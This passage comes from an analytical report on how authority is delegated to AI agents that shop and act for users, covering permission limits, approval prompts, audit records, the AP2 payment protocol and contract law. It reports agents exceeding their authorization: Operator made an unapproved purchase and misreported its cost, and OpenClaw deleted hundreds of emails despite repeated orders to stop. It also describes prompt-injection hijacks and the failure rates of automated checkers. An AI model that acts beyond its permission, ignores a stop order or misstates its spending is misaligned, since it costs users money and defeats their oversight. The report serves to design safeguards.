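Ibrahim and Li also define six types of delegation. Full delegation lets the agent do whatever the user can. Scoped delegation covers only some actions or resources, and conditional delegation applies only in certain circumstances, such as inside the company's network. Temporal delegation ends at a set time. Group delegation needs the approval of several people, which would suit the joint bank account discussed earlier. Depth-bounded delegation lets the permission be passed on at most K more times, so an agent with K =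 0 cannot pass it on at all.

Attenuation can fail when an agent has more than one helper. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent with permission to buy one item asks two others to look for it and allows each to buy one. Neither exceeds its permission, but the user may receive two items. A shared record of how much of the permission remains can prevent this. Each agent must reserve part of the allowance before buying anything, and the system must check what remains and reserve it in a single step so that two agents can't claim the same dollars.

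Retries can cause the same problem. Suppose the shop's reply gets lost and the agent has no confirmation that its order went through. Ordinary software can safely send the same order again with the same identifying number, if the shop recognizes duplicates. An agent may instead try a different brand or split the order in two, and the shop can't recognize this as a second attempt.

### Taking a permission back

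A token obtained in exchange for another may still work after the user revokes the original permission. According to Jones and colleagues, an exchange does not tightly link the old token to the new one, and a platform need not extend a revocation of the old token to the new one. A user could cancel her shopping agent's token while a second agent still holds a working token obtained in exchange for it.

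Ibrahim and Li avoid this by keeping delegations in a graph, a network of links between people, agents and resources. When an agent requests a resource, the system checks for an unbroken path to that agent from a user who is allowed to access the resource. The agent must also have an active session in the right part of the organization. In their example, Bob lets an agent act for him for one hour, and the agent can view a folder that Bob can view. After an hour, the link is no longer valid and the agent loses access. Any second agent it had delegated to would lose the access it had through Bob at the same time.

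Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA in which an agent shared by several people can be authorized through several paths, and keeps its access as long as one independent path remains valid. This makes sense in an office, where one employee shouldn't be able to shut down an agent that others use. But if a colleague had also authorized the coffee agent in Case 4, it could still buy coffee after the user withdrew her permission. It would then be acting under the colleague's authority, and the record should show that.

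Ibrahim and Li assume that one trusted system maintains the graph. A company can set up such a system for its own documents, but a shop, a bank and an agent provider don't share a graph. They have to notify one another, and a notice can arrive late or not at all.

Revoking an agent's permissions also can't undo everything the agent has already started. Zhou and Zhang note that canceling an agent's credential does not cancel an order it has submitted, and that canceling the order requires the shop's cooperation. If an order's outcome is unknown when the user revokes permission, the system can block another attempt, but someone still has to ask the shop whether the first attempt succeeded.

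### A permission for the coffee order

With these tools, "restock the office coffee" could become a permission that the shop enforces:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Merchant | The shop where the office has its account |
| Item type | Coffee |
| Amount | At most $50 in total, including tax and delivery |
| Number of purchases | 1 |
| Expiry | 24 hours after the user grants it |
| Onward delegation | None |

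This stops Case 2. The shop compares the $480 order with the $50 limit and refuses it, however the agent interpreted the user's instruction. The limit of one purchase also matters, because without it the agent could spend the same $480 on ten orders of $48. But the permission must be the agent's only way into the account. If the agent can also use a logged-in browser, the shop may accept the order there without checking these fields.

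In Case 3, the planted text can't make the agent use this permission to send $480 to a stranger, because the permission covers only coffee from one shop. The text might still influence which coffee the agent buys or, if the shop is a marketplace, which seller gets the money. It might also change where the coffee is delivered, because the table has no field for an address. The user can now lose at most $50, and adding an address field would reduce the risk further. If the same agent can access her bank account, that access needs its own limits. They should probably be tighter, since a transfer may be impossible to reverse. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* for stricter controls on irreversible tasks.

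In Case 4, the $480 order on Tuesday fails because of the amount, but a $45 order might succeed, depending on when the user granted the permission. If she granted it on Monday morning, it has expired by Tuesday afternoon, and it no longer matters whether her withdrawal reached anyone. If she granted it on Monday evening, the shop has to know that she revoked it. Hardt allows two kinds of token, one that the shop looks up in its records and one that contains the permission itself. A shop that accepts the second kind without checking for revocations will honor it until it expires. Complete mediation would require the shop to check every time. Because onward delegation is banned, there is at least no second agent to stop.

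Case 1 is only partly solved. A $480 payment for a year's subscription exceeds the limit, so the shop refuses it. A subscription billed at $40 a month might pass, depending on whether the shop's definition of the field counts it as one purchase. Another field could forbid recurring payments, but the agent couldn't learn from any field that the office hates dark roast or already has a full cupboard. The user in Case 1 also never mentioned $50, so someone or something else has to supply that number.

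### Who writes the rules, and which platforms accept them

Most people will not fill in a table of permissions before asking an agent to order coffee, and those who try may get it wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that users make errors when they have to translate what they want to protect into a very different language. Plain English is easier, but South and colleagues consider it too imprecise to be the only control. "Private emails", for example, can mean different things in different contexts.

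One proposal is to have a language model draft the rules. For example, a user might write that an agent may read and write in a project's directories but not in the financial folders. The model turns this into a formal policy that lists the folders, and the user corrects or approves it. Ordinary software then enforces the policy. The proposal also recommends focusing on resources, such as folders, accounts and websites, because these are easier to list than everything an agent might do with them.

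The model can also make mistakes when it translates the user's instructions into a draft permission. It might write $500 for $50, or leave out the ban on subscriptions. South and colleagues leave the reliability of this translation to future work. A mistake in the draft is still less dangerous than one at the checkout, because the user can catch it before the agent spends anything. She is more likely to notice a wrong number than a missing rule, so the software should forbid whatever the draft omits. The model should also write the draft from the user's own words, before it reads any web pages. Otherwise an instruction planted in a page could end up in the permission, which is meant to limit the harm such instructions can do.

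Zhou and Zhang suggest granting permission in stages, so the user would not have to guess. The agent first gets permission only to look around. It then proposes an order, say two kilos of dark roast for $38, and the permission to buy can cover exactly that order. This interrupts the user again, and it works only if she reads the proposal.

Platforms are the harder obstacle. RFC 9396 provides a format for detailed permissions, but each platform has to decide which details it will accept and build the checks. As of June 2026, software had no standard way to find out which details a platform accepts. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) aims to provide one. Besides the small shops with no interface for outside software, some platforms offer only a broad scope, which can't express the user's narrower limits. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a policy that lets an agent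 send one summary to Alice. If the mail service supports only a general permission to send mail, it will check the credential correctly and still deliver the summary if the agent addresses it to Bob.

Where the platform won't enforce a limit, the agent provider can. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, which intercepts requests from the agent's browser and matches them to actions such as making a purchase. It could block a $480 order at a shop that doesn't support OAuth. But someone has to identify which requests on each website amount to a purchase and update that list when the site changes. The shop also doesn't know about the limit, so it can't enforce it if the provider's filter fails.

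A user can also give the agent a payment card with a $50 limit. The card issuer can then decline a $480 charge without knowing whether it is for coffee.

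## Whether approving each important step protects the user

Fixed limits can block an order that costs too much, but they can't determine whether the user would like the hotel or still needs the flight. For such questions, agent providers use approval prompts, which require the user to confirm a step before the agent takes it. In principle, this closes the gap in her consent, because she sees the actual order before agreeing to it. But she has to read the prompt, understand it and answer in time to stop the order.

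### When agents stop to ask

OpenAI's safeguards depend on the type of action. ChatGPT's agent asks before "taking actions with real-world consequences," such as buying something or sending an email, and refuses high-risk tasks such as bank transfers, according to company statements quoted by AARP, the US organization for older people. Anthropic relies more on an automated judgment of risk. On October 22, 2026, the company announced that "auto mode" would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), software reviews each action in the user's place, allowing safe actions and blocking risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another approach.

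OpenAI's list is close to what people ask for. In Apple's *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, a researcher secretly played the agent for 20 participants. 9to5Mac reported that the participants wanted more control over purchases, changes to account or payment details, and messages to other people. They didn't want to supervise every step, because they could then have done the task themselves.

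Prompts also differ in what they show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four designs. The simplest omits the details of the action, and the second includes them. The other two also show the rules that apply and the agent's earlier steps. One lists the steps in chronological order, and the other organizes them around their combined effect. This last design helps when each step looks harmless by itself. For example, a $48 coffee order looks normal unless the prompt shows that it is the tenth that day.

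Many real approval prompts don't tell users enough about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 31 of them, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A user who approved a routine-looking request to run a script authorized everything in it.

If the user is away, the agent can wait, stop or carry on. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, stops in some cases. When it runs with no screen on which to ask the user, it shuts down after the automated check has blocked it three times in a row or 20 times in total. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests holding only the steps that depend on the missing answer, so an agent waiting for approval of a coffee order could go on sorting receipts. If the agent orders the coffee before asking, the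 user has been notified rather than given control, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out.

### The $31 eggs

In *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025), technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator, then OpenAI's browser agent, in February 2025 to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered." He logged in to grocery services for the agent without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to another service, Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his card app alerted him to a purchase.

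The eggs cost $13.19. Fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, which Operator wrongly reported as $19.68.

Fowler had authorized a search. The shop's session and the saved card also allowed a purchase, so preventing one depended on OpenAI's rule that Operator must ask before buying anything. OpenAI told him that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. According to *Computer Use Gains Momentum*, a second model also monitored Operator and paused it if its behavior looked suspicious, but a grocery order on a grocery site may not have looked suspicious. Fowler might have been able to cancel when the alert came, but the eggs arrived, and his column mentions no refund.

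### The deleted inbox

A year later Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini in her home. After trying it for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, she asked it to look through her real one and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to."

The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier material to make room in the model's working memory. Yue's instruction disappeared in the process. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and a screenshot of the chat, in which the agent runs commands to trash everything older than February 15 that isn't on a list of messages to keep. She asked what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., told it not to do that at 6:01, and told it to stop at 6:02 and again, in capitals, at 6:03. It kept going until she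 ran to the computer and killed the processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it had deleted hundreds of emails by then.

Yue had authorized reading and suggesting, but the ban on acting existed only as a sentence in a chat, while the agent's access to the account included deletion. A read-only permission would have survived any amount of compaction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that OpenClaw also has a memory file whose contents survive compaction. Readers told Yue that the single word "stop" would have halted the agent. Her longer messages, such as "Stop don't do anything," evidently did not. She called it a "rookie mistake," but it is hard to blame her much for not knowing that the wording mattered.

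Yue's loss may have been partly reversible, because the commands in the screenshot moved messages to the trash. Administrators of work accounts can also restore mail for 25 days after permanent deletion, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, but hers was a personal inbox. It is unclear from press reports whether she got the messages back.

### How often people approve, and what they miss

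Neither Fowler nor Yue had a chance to approve anything, but most users of programming agents are asked for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August 2026 figure was 97%.

If 97 of every 100 commands are safe, an attentive user will approve 97, so a 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. The settings people choose are more informative. As of June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

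Experienced users rely more on automatic approval. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, as jc-aiwiki summarizes it, use of automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to more than 40% among people with at least 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% to around 9%, so experienced users may be replacing advance approval with watching and stepping in. The study, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), cautions that some users were probably just changing a default they disliked. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) gave another explanation, describing how they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and skipped review when short of time.

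Anthropic ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing which behavior the study measured. Partway through, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so 13.6% may be too low an estimate for people protecting their own files. Anthropic also used the result to argue for making its automated check the default. The low stakes are less likely to explain the decline within sessions, since they were just as low at the start.

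People also miss errors when the task is familiar and they have been asked to look for them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had twelve employees of a large technology firm supervise a web agent on three tasks at once. One of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart went wrong. So did ten of twelve attempts to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them got the right answer.

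The team then built a clearer display, with a checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, and tested it on twelve other people. Accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73% for the old display. But people who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence in it at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the old display. In an earlier round, participants had often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. The studies were small and used agents running on models no newer than GPT-5. Today's agents make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to spot.

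### From code to coffee

Data on how often programmers approve an agent's actions are a poor guide to how often shoppers would. A programmer may face hundreds of prompts a day, many of them containing code whose effects are hard to work out. Someone ordering coffee might see one prompt with a price on it, and most people could spot a charge of $480 that should have been $40. Programmers can also often restore an earlier version of their files, so approving quickly is less reckless for them than it would be for someone making a bank transfer.

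The effect of repetition probably carries over to users. If an agent runs twenty errands a day and asks about each, its user will soon be in the testers' position. The aquarium study also suggests that plain language isn't enough, because a prompt with a clear total can still hide a guess the agent made in reaching it. None of this evidence shows how often people would catch a wrong payee on a banking prompt.

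### Asking less, at better moments

An agent that asks for approval at every step wears users out, but one that seldom asks leaves errors undiscovered until they are hard to fix. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource and concludes that too many requests can make a system less safe. An attacker could exploit this by sending the reviewer many harmless requests before a harmful one. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) looks for the checking schedule that takes the least total time, including the time spent finding mistakes and redoing the work. That goal suits a task like making a slide deck, but when an agent makes a payment, the user cares less about time than about whether she can get the money back.

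Reversibility is therefore a better test of when to ask. An agent can search, fill a basket and write a draft without asking, because the user can discard all of it. It should ask before emailing someone else or paying a new recipient. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents choose the reversible version of an act when one exists, such as moving a file to the trash instead of erasing it. Whether the user can reverse an act also depends on how many items it affects and how much time there is to undo it. One email is easy to restore from the trash, but Yue would have had to sort through hundreds before the trash emptied.

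The purchase amount is useful as a second test for when an agent should ask for approval, but it is weak alone. A $50 threshold would have allowed Fowler's egg purchase without a prompt. Recurring payments can also stay under such a limit, so they should trigger a prompt whatever the amount.

In Case 1, the vague instruction, a prompt reading "$480, one year of deliveries" would probably have protected the user, provided she hadn't seen twenty other prompts that day. In Case 2, the prompt would have to state that the order broke her $50 limit. Otherwise she would have to remember the limit herself, which she gave the agent a rule to avoid. In Case 3, the hijack, the prompt would have to take the payee's name and the amount from the payment request itself, since planted text could also shape the agent's description of the payment. In Case 4, a prompt on Tuesday would give the user another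 chance to stop a purchase she had already forbidden on Monday.

Another approach is to ask users to approve the agent's plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently read plans more critically, though some of those rejections may reflect a change of mind rather than a caught error. A plan also can't include what the agent will only discover later, such as a missing ticket price.

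### Delay with a chance to undo

An agent could hold an order for an hour, tell the user and let it proceed unless she objects. This interrupts her less than a prompt, and it would have made Fowler's card alert a real opportunity to refuse. It won't work for the last seat on a flight or a transfer that settles at once. It also means that a purchase goes through if the user doesn't respond, perhaps because she is asleep, whereas an unanswered prompt would have blocked it. Delay is a reasonable extra protection for acts she has already authorized in outline, but it is worse than a prompt for acts she hasn't.

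### A second model as checker

The block rate of Anthropic's automated check stayed flat however long the session lasted. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or the web pages the agent has read, which could contain planted instructions.

The checker is weakest at judging whether the user authorized an action, which is the most important question here. In an early evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the checker treated this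 as permission to overwrite the project's history. A checker with the same weakness might treat "restock the office coffee" as permission to buy a year's subscription.

In testing, auto mode added little protection against hijacking because Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. The testing firm Trajectory Labs made 720 attack attempts, and none succeeded against Claude models with auto mode on, but the success rate without it was only 0.09%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That seems right for large payments too, and users will have more attention for these reviews if the checker handles the routine steps.

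### Whether a tired click makes the user responsible

An agent provider can argue that the user made the final decision, since the prompt was on her screen and she could have refused. It can add that people are routinely held to documents they sign without reading, and that asking for approval would be pointless for everyone if a click never counted.

A user's approval is a good reason to hold her responsible when the prompt was rare, came before the act and stated what would happen. Someone who gets one request a week and approves "$480, renews every year" without reading it has been careless with her own money and should bear much of the loss.

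Asking users to approve each important step protects them poorly by the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon. The provider chose how often to ask and what to show, and it can measure how users respond. Once it knows that they catch one dangerous request in twenty, it can't reasonably treat their approval as the main safeguard. Jenkins and colleagues hold that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, an understanding of the situation, the authority to act and procedures to follow. A prompt that shows an unreadable command gives the user the power to intervene and little else. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call the result "an illusion of accountability."

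According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) draws on fieldwork in a biology laboratory to argue against leaving oversight to the individual user. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, uses that term for companies blaming their algorithms. With a record of approvals, a company can instead blame the user who clicked, which can make her what some scholars call a "moral crumple zone".

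A user who turns off approval prompts has made a more deliberate choice than one who clicks through them. In 80 of the 290 file incidents, the agent had automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. If the provider offered a workable middle setting and the user declined it, she accepted the risk of the agent's ordinary mistakes, but not the risk that it would break a limit or pay a stranger.

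## What records can prove about who authorized an act

An agent provider that blames the user for approving a purchase should be able to show that she approved it. After an agent makes a costly mistake, accountability, which scholars sometimes call "answerability," requires explaining what the user asked for, what she allowed, what happened and which software did it.

Several companies may have accurate records of an act and still be unable to show who authorized it. In Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has an order from her account, the agent provider has her instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge, but nothing in these records links the charge to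 the task.

### The questions in a dispute

| Question | Record that would answer it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask for? | Her original words and the time | Agent provider |
| What did she allow? | The permission she approved | Agent provider, and the platform if it received a copy |
| Which software acted, and for whom? | An agent identifier linked to her account | Agent provider, and the platform if the agent identified itself |
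| What did the agent read and do? | The agent's action log | Agent provider |
| What did the shop agree to sell? | The final order, with price and terms | Shop |
| Where did the money go? | The payment record | Bank or card network |
| Had she withdrawn permission? | Her notice of revocation and the time | Whoever received it |

The agent provider holds most of this evidence. The user may have only a chat history, a confirmation email and a card statement.

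### Linking the logs

An action log lists an agent's steps in order, such as the pages it opened and the buttons it clicked. A shop the agent uses has a separate log with its own customer numbers, so an investigator has to work out which entries belong together. Luitel's article in Stuff proposes a task reference, a random identifier for one job that is sent with every request and stored by each company. Engineers already use something similar to trace an operation through several services. The reference gives the agent no authority, so the provider would also sign a record linking the reference to the user's account, the agent and the limits the user approved.

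An investigator also needs to know whether anyone has edited the log. One way to check uses a hash, a short string computed from a text that changes if the text is edited. If each entry contains the hash of the previous one, an edited entry will no longer match the hash stored in the next. The company could hide the edit by recomputing all the later hashes, unless an outsider has kept a copy of one of the originals, which would no longer match.

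### Identifying the agent and its owner

Thousands of copies of an agent may run at once, so a product name doesn't show which copy acted. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) requires an identifier that every agent has and no two share. A hash of the model's weights fails this test because every copy of a release has the same hash. The paper proposes decentralized identifiers, which software creates from a public key without a central registrar. An agent proves an identifier is its own by signing a message with the matching private key.

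The key does not show which model is running, so Ramil and colleagues propose comparing an agent's behavior with its registered description. This check would flag an agent described as responding within 200 milliseconds if it took 220. They acknowledge that it would miss a substituted model that stayed within every tolerance.

Their paper also defines two relationships between a person and an agent. Ownership binds an agent to the human who is responsible for it, while delegation gives the agent a temporary right to act. In their example, Alice owns AgentX and lets it trade up to $50,000 between times t₁ and t₂. Alice signs a credential that states this, and the agent presents it when it wants to trade. For a user u, an agent a, a permission p and a time t, the rule is:

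Authorized(u, a, p, t) ⇔ Own(u, a) ∧ Del(u, a, p, t₁, t₂) ∧ t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂ ∧ ¬Revoked(u, a, p, t)

An act is authorized only if the user owns the agent, she has delegated this permission to it, the time falls within the agreed period, and she has not revoked the permission. Under this rule the purchase in Case 4, the late revocation, is unauthorized, and the records would prove it. The rule uses the time when a shared ledger finalizes each entry, not when someone sends it. If a revocation and a purchase are both waiting to be finalized, the model doesn't determine which came first.

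The formula also doesn't track the total traded. The paper gives Alice's $50,000 as a maximum trade size, so AgentX could apparently make ten trades of that size. The definition of ownership is a bigger problem, because it makes the owner responsible before anyone has asked why the agent failed. That may suit a trader who runs her own software, but a subscriber to Muse or Dots doesn't choose its model or control its updates, so a record naming her as owner can't show that she should be held responsible for a fault in it.

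Other designs leave out the owner and focus on the permission. IETF's *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (2026), a draft standard from September, describes a signed credential with three parts: what the agent may do, the constraints on it and how long the authorization lasts.

### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. More than 60 firms supported it, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. The protocol uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user allowed an agent to buy or pay. At launch these included an "intent mandate" and a "cart mandate." *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* instead has a checkout mandate for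 the order and a payment mandate for the money.

Besides the agent, the shop and the shop's payment processor, the protocol involves a credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the user's card. It also needs a "trusted surface," a screen that shows the user what she is approving. No language model may run this screen. If the user is present, the purchase goes as follows, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*:

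1. Order: The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the resulting order.
2. Drafts: The agent drafts both mandates. The checkout mandate contains the shop's signed order. The payment mandate names the payee, the amount and the card. Both include the same hash of the order, so neither will work with a different one.
3. Approval: The trusted surface shows the user the contents, checks her identity, perhaps by fingerprint, and signs both mandates.
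4. Token: The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a token for this purchase. The provider may also share the mandate with the card network.
5. Purchase: The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop checks the mandate against the current order and starts the payment.
6. Receipts: The processor checks the payment mandate and signs a payment receipt. The shop signs a checkout receipt.

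The card network can therefore learn that $480 went to a coffee shop without learning that it paid for a year's subscription. In a dispute, someone who holds the checkout mandate has to supply it, and the hash shows that it belongs to that payment.

If the user wants the agent to buy something while she is away, she signs "open" mandates that contain limits instead of an exact order. They also contain the agent's public key, so other software can't use them. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs "closed" mandates for it and presents them with the open ones. The companies then check the order against her limits. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the open mandates allow one pair of gold sneakers from one shop for at most $200 and expire after an hour. The agent then signs closed mandates for a pair costing $199.

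| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| User approves | The exact order and payment | Limits on the order and payment |
| Shop signs | The order and a receipt | The order and a receipt |
| Agent signs | Neither mandate | The exact order and payment |
| Card network may receive | The exact payment | The exact payment and the relevant limits |

If a shop can't tell whether an order meets the limits, it can return an error, which brings the user back to approve the order herself. If the shop doesn't recognize a type of limit, it must treat the check as failed.

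### Three of the cases under AP2

In Case 1, the vague instruction, if the user was present and the screen showed "$480, one year of deliveries," her signature shows that she approved that order. If she was absent, the agent first had to turn "restock the office coffee" into limits. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and one type of limit lists the acceptable products. If that list included a 12-month coffee plan and she approved it without noticing that it was a subscription, the order would still pass every check.

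AP2 does not specify how an agent works out what the user wants, and it defines no field for the user's original words. If the provider kept those words, an investigator could see that the agent had turned "restock" into a year's deliveries, but the record would not settle whether that was a reasonable interpretation.

AP2 is most useful in Case 2, the broken limit. If the open payment mandate sets a $50 maximum, the credential provider must refuse a $480 payment and return a signed error. If the provider let the payment through, the records would show both amounts and expose the failed check.

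This works only if the agent writes the $50 limit into the mandate. If it wrote $500 and the user didn't notice, the signed record would support the shop, and only the provider's chat log would show her original limit. The units could also cause trouble, because version 0.2 defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, while the example beside the definition gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. If the agent buys through a logged-in browser with a saved card, there may be no mandate.

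For Case 3, the hijack, AP2 assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. If the open mandate lists the permitted payees, the credential provider will refuse to pay anyone else. Without such a list, a payment within the amount limit could pass, and its mandate would look the same as one for a legitimate payment. The planted text would appear only in the agent's action log, and only if the provider had recorded the page.

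A hijacked agent might also try to use one open mandate for several purchases. The specification forbids this unless the agent has received a rejection for the previous attempt. Credential providers and networks may refuse overlapping mandates but don't have to, so part of the protection depends on ordinary software inside the agent. AP2 still lists real-time bank transfers as a future addition, so a transfer from the user's online bank might have no mandate either.

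### What a valid signature leaves open

A digital signature shows that someone used a particular key to sign particular content, and that nobody has changed the content since, but the key may not belong to the user. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two models. In one, the user's signature relies on a credential in which an outside issuer vouches for the trusted surface. In the other, the agent provider shows the user the mandate on its own screen and signs it with its own key.

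The second model is simpler, but its signature is only the provider's statement that she agreed. If a display fault hid the word "annual," the signature would still be valid. An outside issuer usually has less reason to defend the agent, so its evidence should carry more weight.

A working approval screen doesn't prove that the user understood what she was approving. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. A fingerprint check would have made it easier to prove that they approved it, but the testers would have been no better informed.

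### Evidence without a remedy

Luitel criticizes AP2 in Stuff for not specifying who bears a loss, how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it. Fortune's reprint of the article, *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), has a harsher headline, which describes the protocol as "no help when it buys something you didn't approve." That overstates the problem, since a payment limit can block such a purchase before any money moves.

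The specification is consistent with Luitel's narrower points. It puts dispute resolution, retention and retrieval outside its scope, and AP2's documentation describes the evidence as support for payment networks as they set their own liability rules. Leaving the question of who pays to others is reasonable because a technical standard can't override payment law, but this is a weak reason to leave out retention and retrieval. AP2 sends the signed receipts to the agent and the companies involved, and it lists all of them, but not the user, as parties that may be able to produce the mandates. The user may therefore have to request the evidence from the company she is accusing.

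Supporters of AP2 emphasize proof. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, argues for open standards and verifiable human authorization in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). PayPal wants people and companies, such as the user, the shop and the card issuer, to be accountable instead of the agent. PayPal is right that software can't answer for a loss, but its examples leave out the agent provider, which holds most of the evidence.

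On July 21, 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for proving delegation. According to Luitel, the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved. NIST's own project, which it outlined in February, starts with agents inside organizations and leaves consumer agents for later.

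Industry may agree on a standard sooner. Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others are developing an open one for how personal agents deal with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026).

### The costs of keeping records

To reveal a hijack, a log has to include what the agent read, and that may include messages from the user's doctor as well as the planted text. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) notes that agents retain context across sessions, tools and platforms, and concludes that privacy frameworks built around separate apps are no longer enough. A shared task reference adds to the privacy problem because it can link a person's activity at several companies. Luitel proposes making the reference short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task.

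AP2 reduces what each company learns. If the user allows three shops, the agent doesn't have to tell the one it chooses about the other two. The shop receives the checkout mandate, but the user's maximum price is in the payment mandate, so it is harder for the shop to charge the most she would pay. This protection is weaker if the shop processes its own payments.

If the provider deletes the log after a week, the evidence may be gone before the user opens her card statement, but years of complete logs would be a detailed record of her life. The provider could reduce this conflict by giving her a signed copy of her instruction and the approved limits when the task begins, since these are short and she already knows what they contain.

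The provider, whose software may have caused the loss, would still hold the full action log. According to a 2026 Fortune opinion piece on business agents, companies' logs and oversight committees are necessary but "stop short of independent verification." Chained hashes can expose an altered entry, but not a step that the provider never recorded. An outside auditor could compare the log with the shop's and the bank's records, though neither contains the pages the agent read. If the provider had a duty to keep a record of those pages and can't produce it, whoever decides the dispute should count the gap against the provider.

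## When an agent's act binds the user in contract

A user who can prove she never agreed to a $480 coffee subscription may still owe the shop the money. Contract law generally goes by what a person's words and conduct reasonably convey to the other side, since a shop can't see what a customer privately meant. If an agent placed the order, a court has to decide whether the order counts as the user's act (lawyers call this attribution) and whether a mistake releases her from the contract. Even if she is bound to the shop, she may have a right to a refund from her bank or a claim against the agent provider.

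### Two models

In the tool model, the software's act is the user's act, as if she had clicked the button herself. Whether the software had permission to act is not a separate question, just as it isn't for a fax machine that sends an order. The user is bound by what her chosen tool does, even when it malfunctions, unless general contract law releases her.

The agency model applies the rules for human representatives to software agents. An employee who buys for an office can bind the employer, called the principal, but only within the employee's actual or apparent authority. South and colleagues say these rules are meant to protect outsiders, who shouldn't have to work out who is ultimately responsible before doing business.

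Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's influential summary of US common law, a representative has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to act. Some of this authority is implied. For example, an assistant told to restock the coffee may pay for delivery, because the coffee won't arrive otherwise. The law firm FKKS suggests that a user's commands and settings could give software express authority, and that implied authority might arise if the user has repeatedly let it do a kind of task without intervening. On that view, a user who ignores her agent's purchases for months may be expanding its authority.

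Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that a representative has authority and that belief is traceable to the principal's words or conduct. Suppose an office manager introduces her assistant to a shop as the office's buyer, then privately tells him to spend no more than $50. If he orders $480 worth of coffee, the shop can enforce the order unless it knew about the limit. The assistant can't create apparent authority merely by claiming to have authority.

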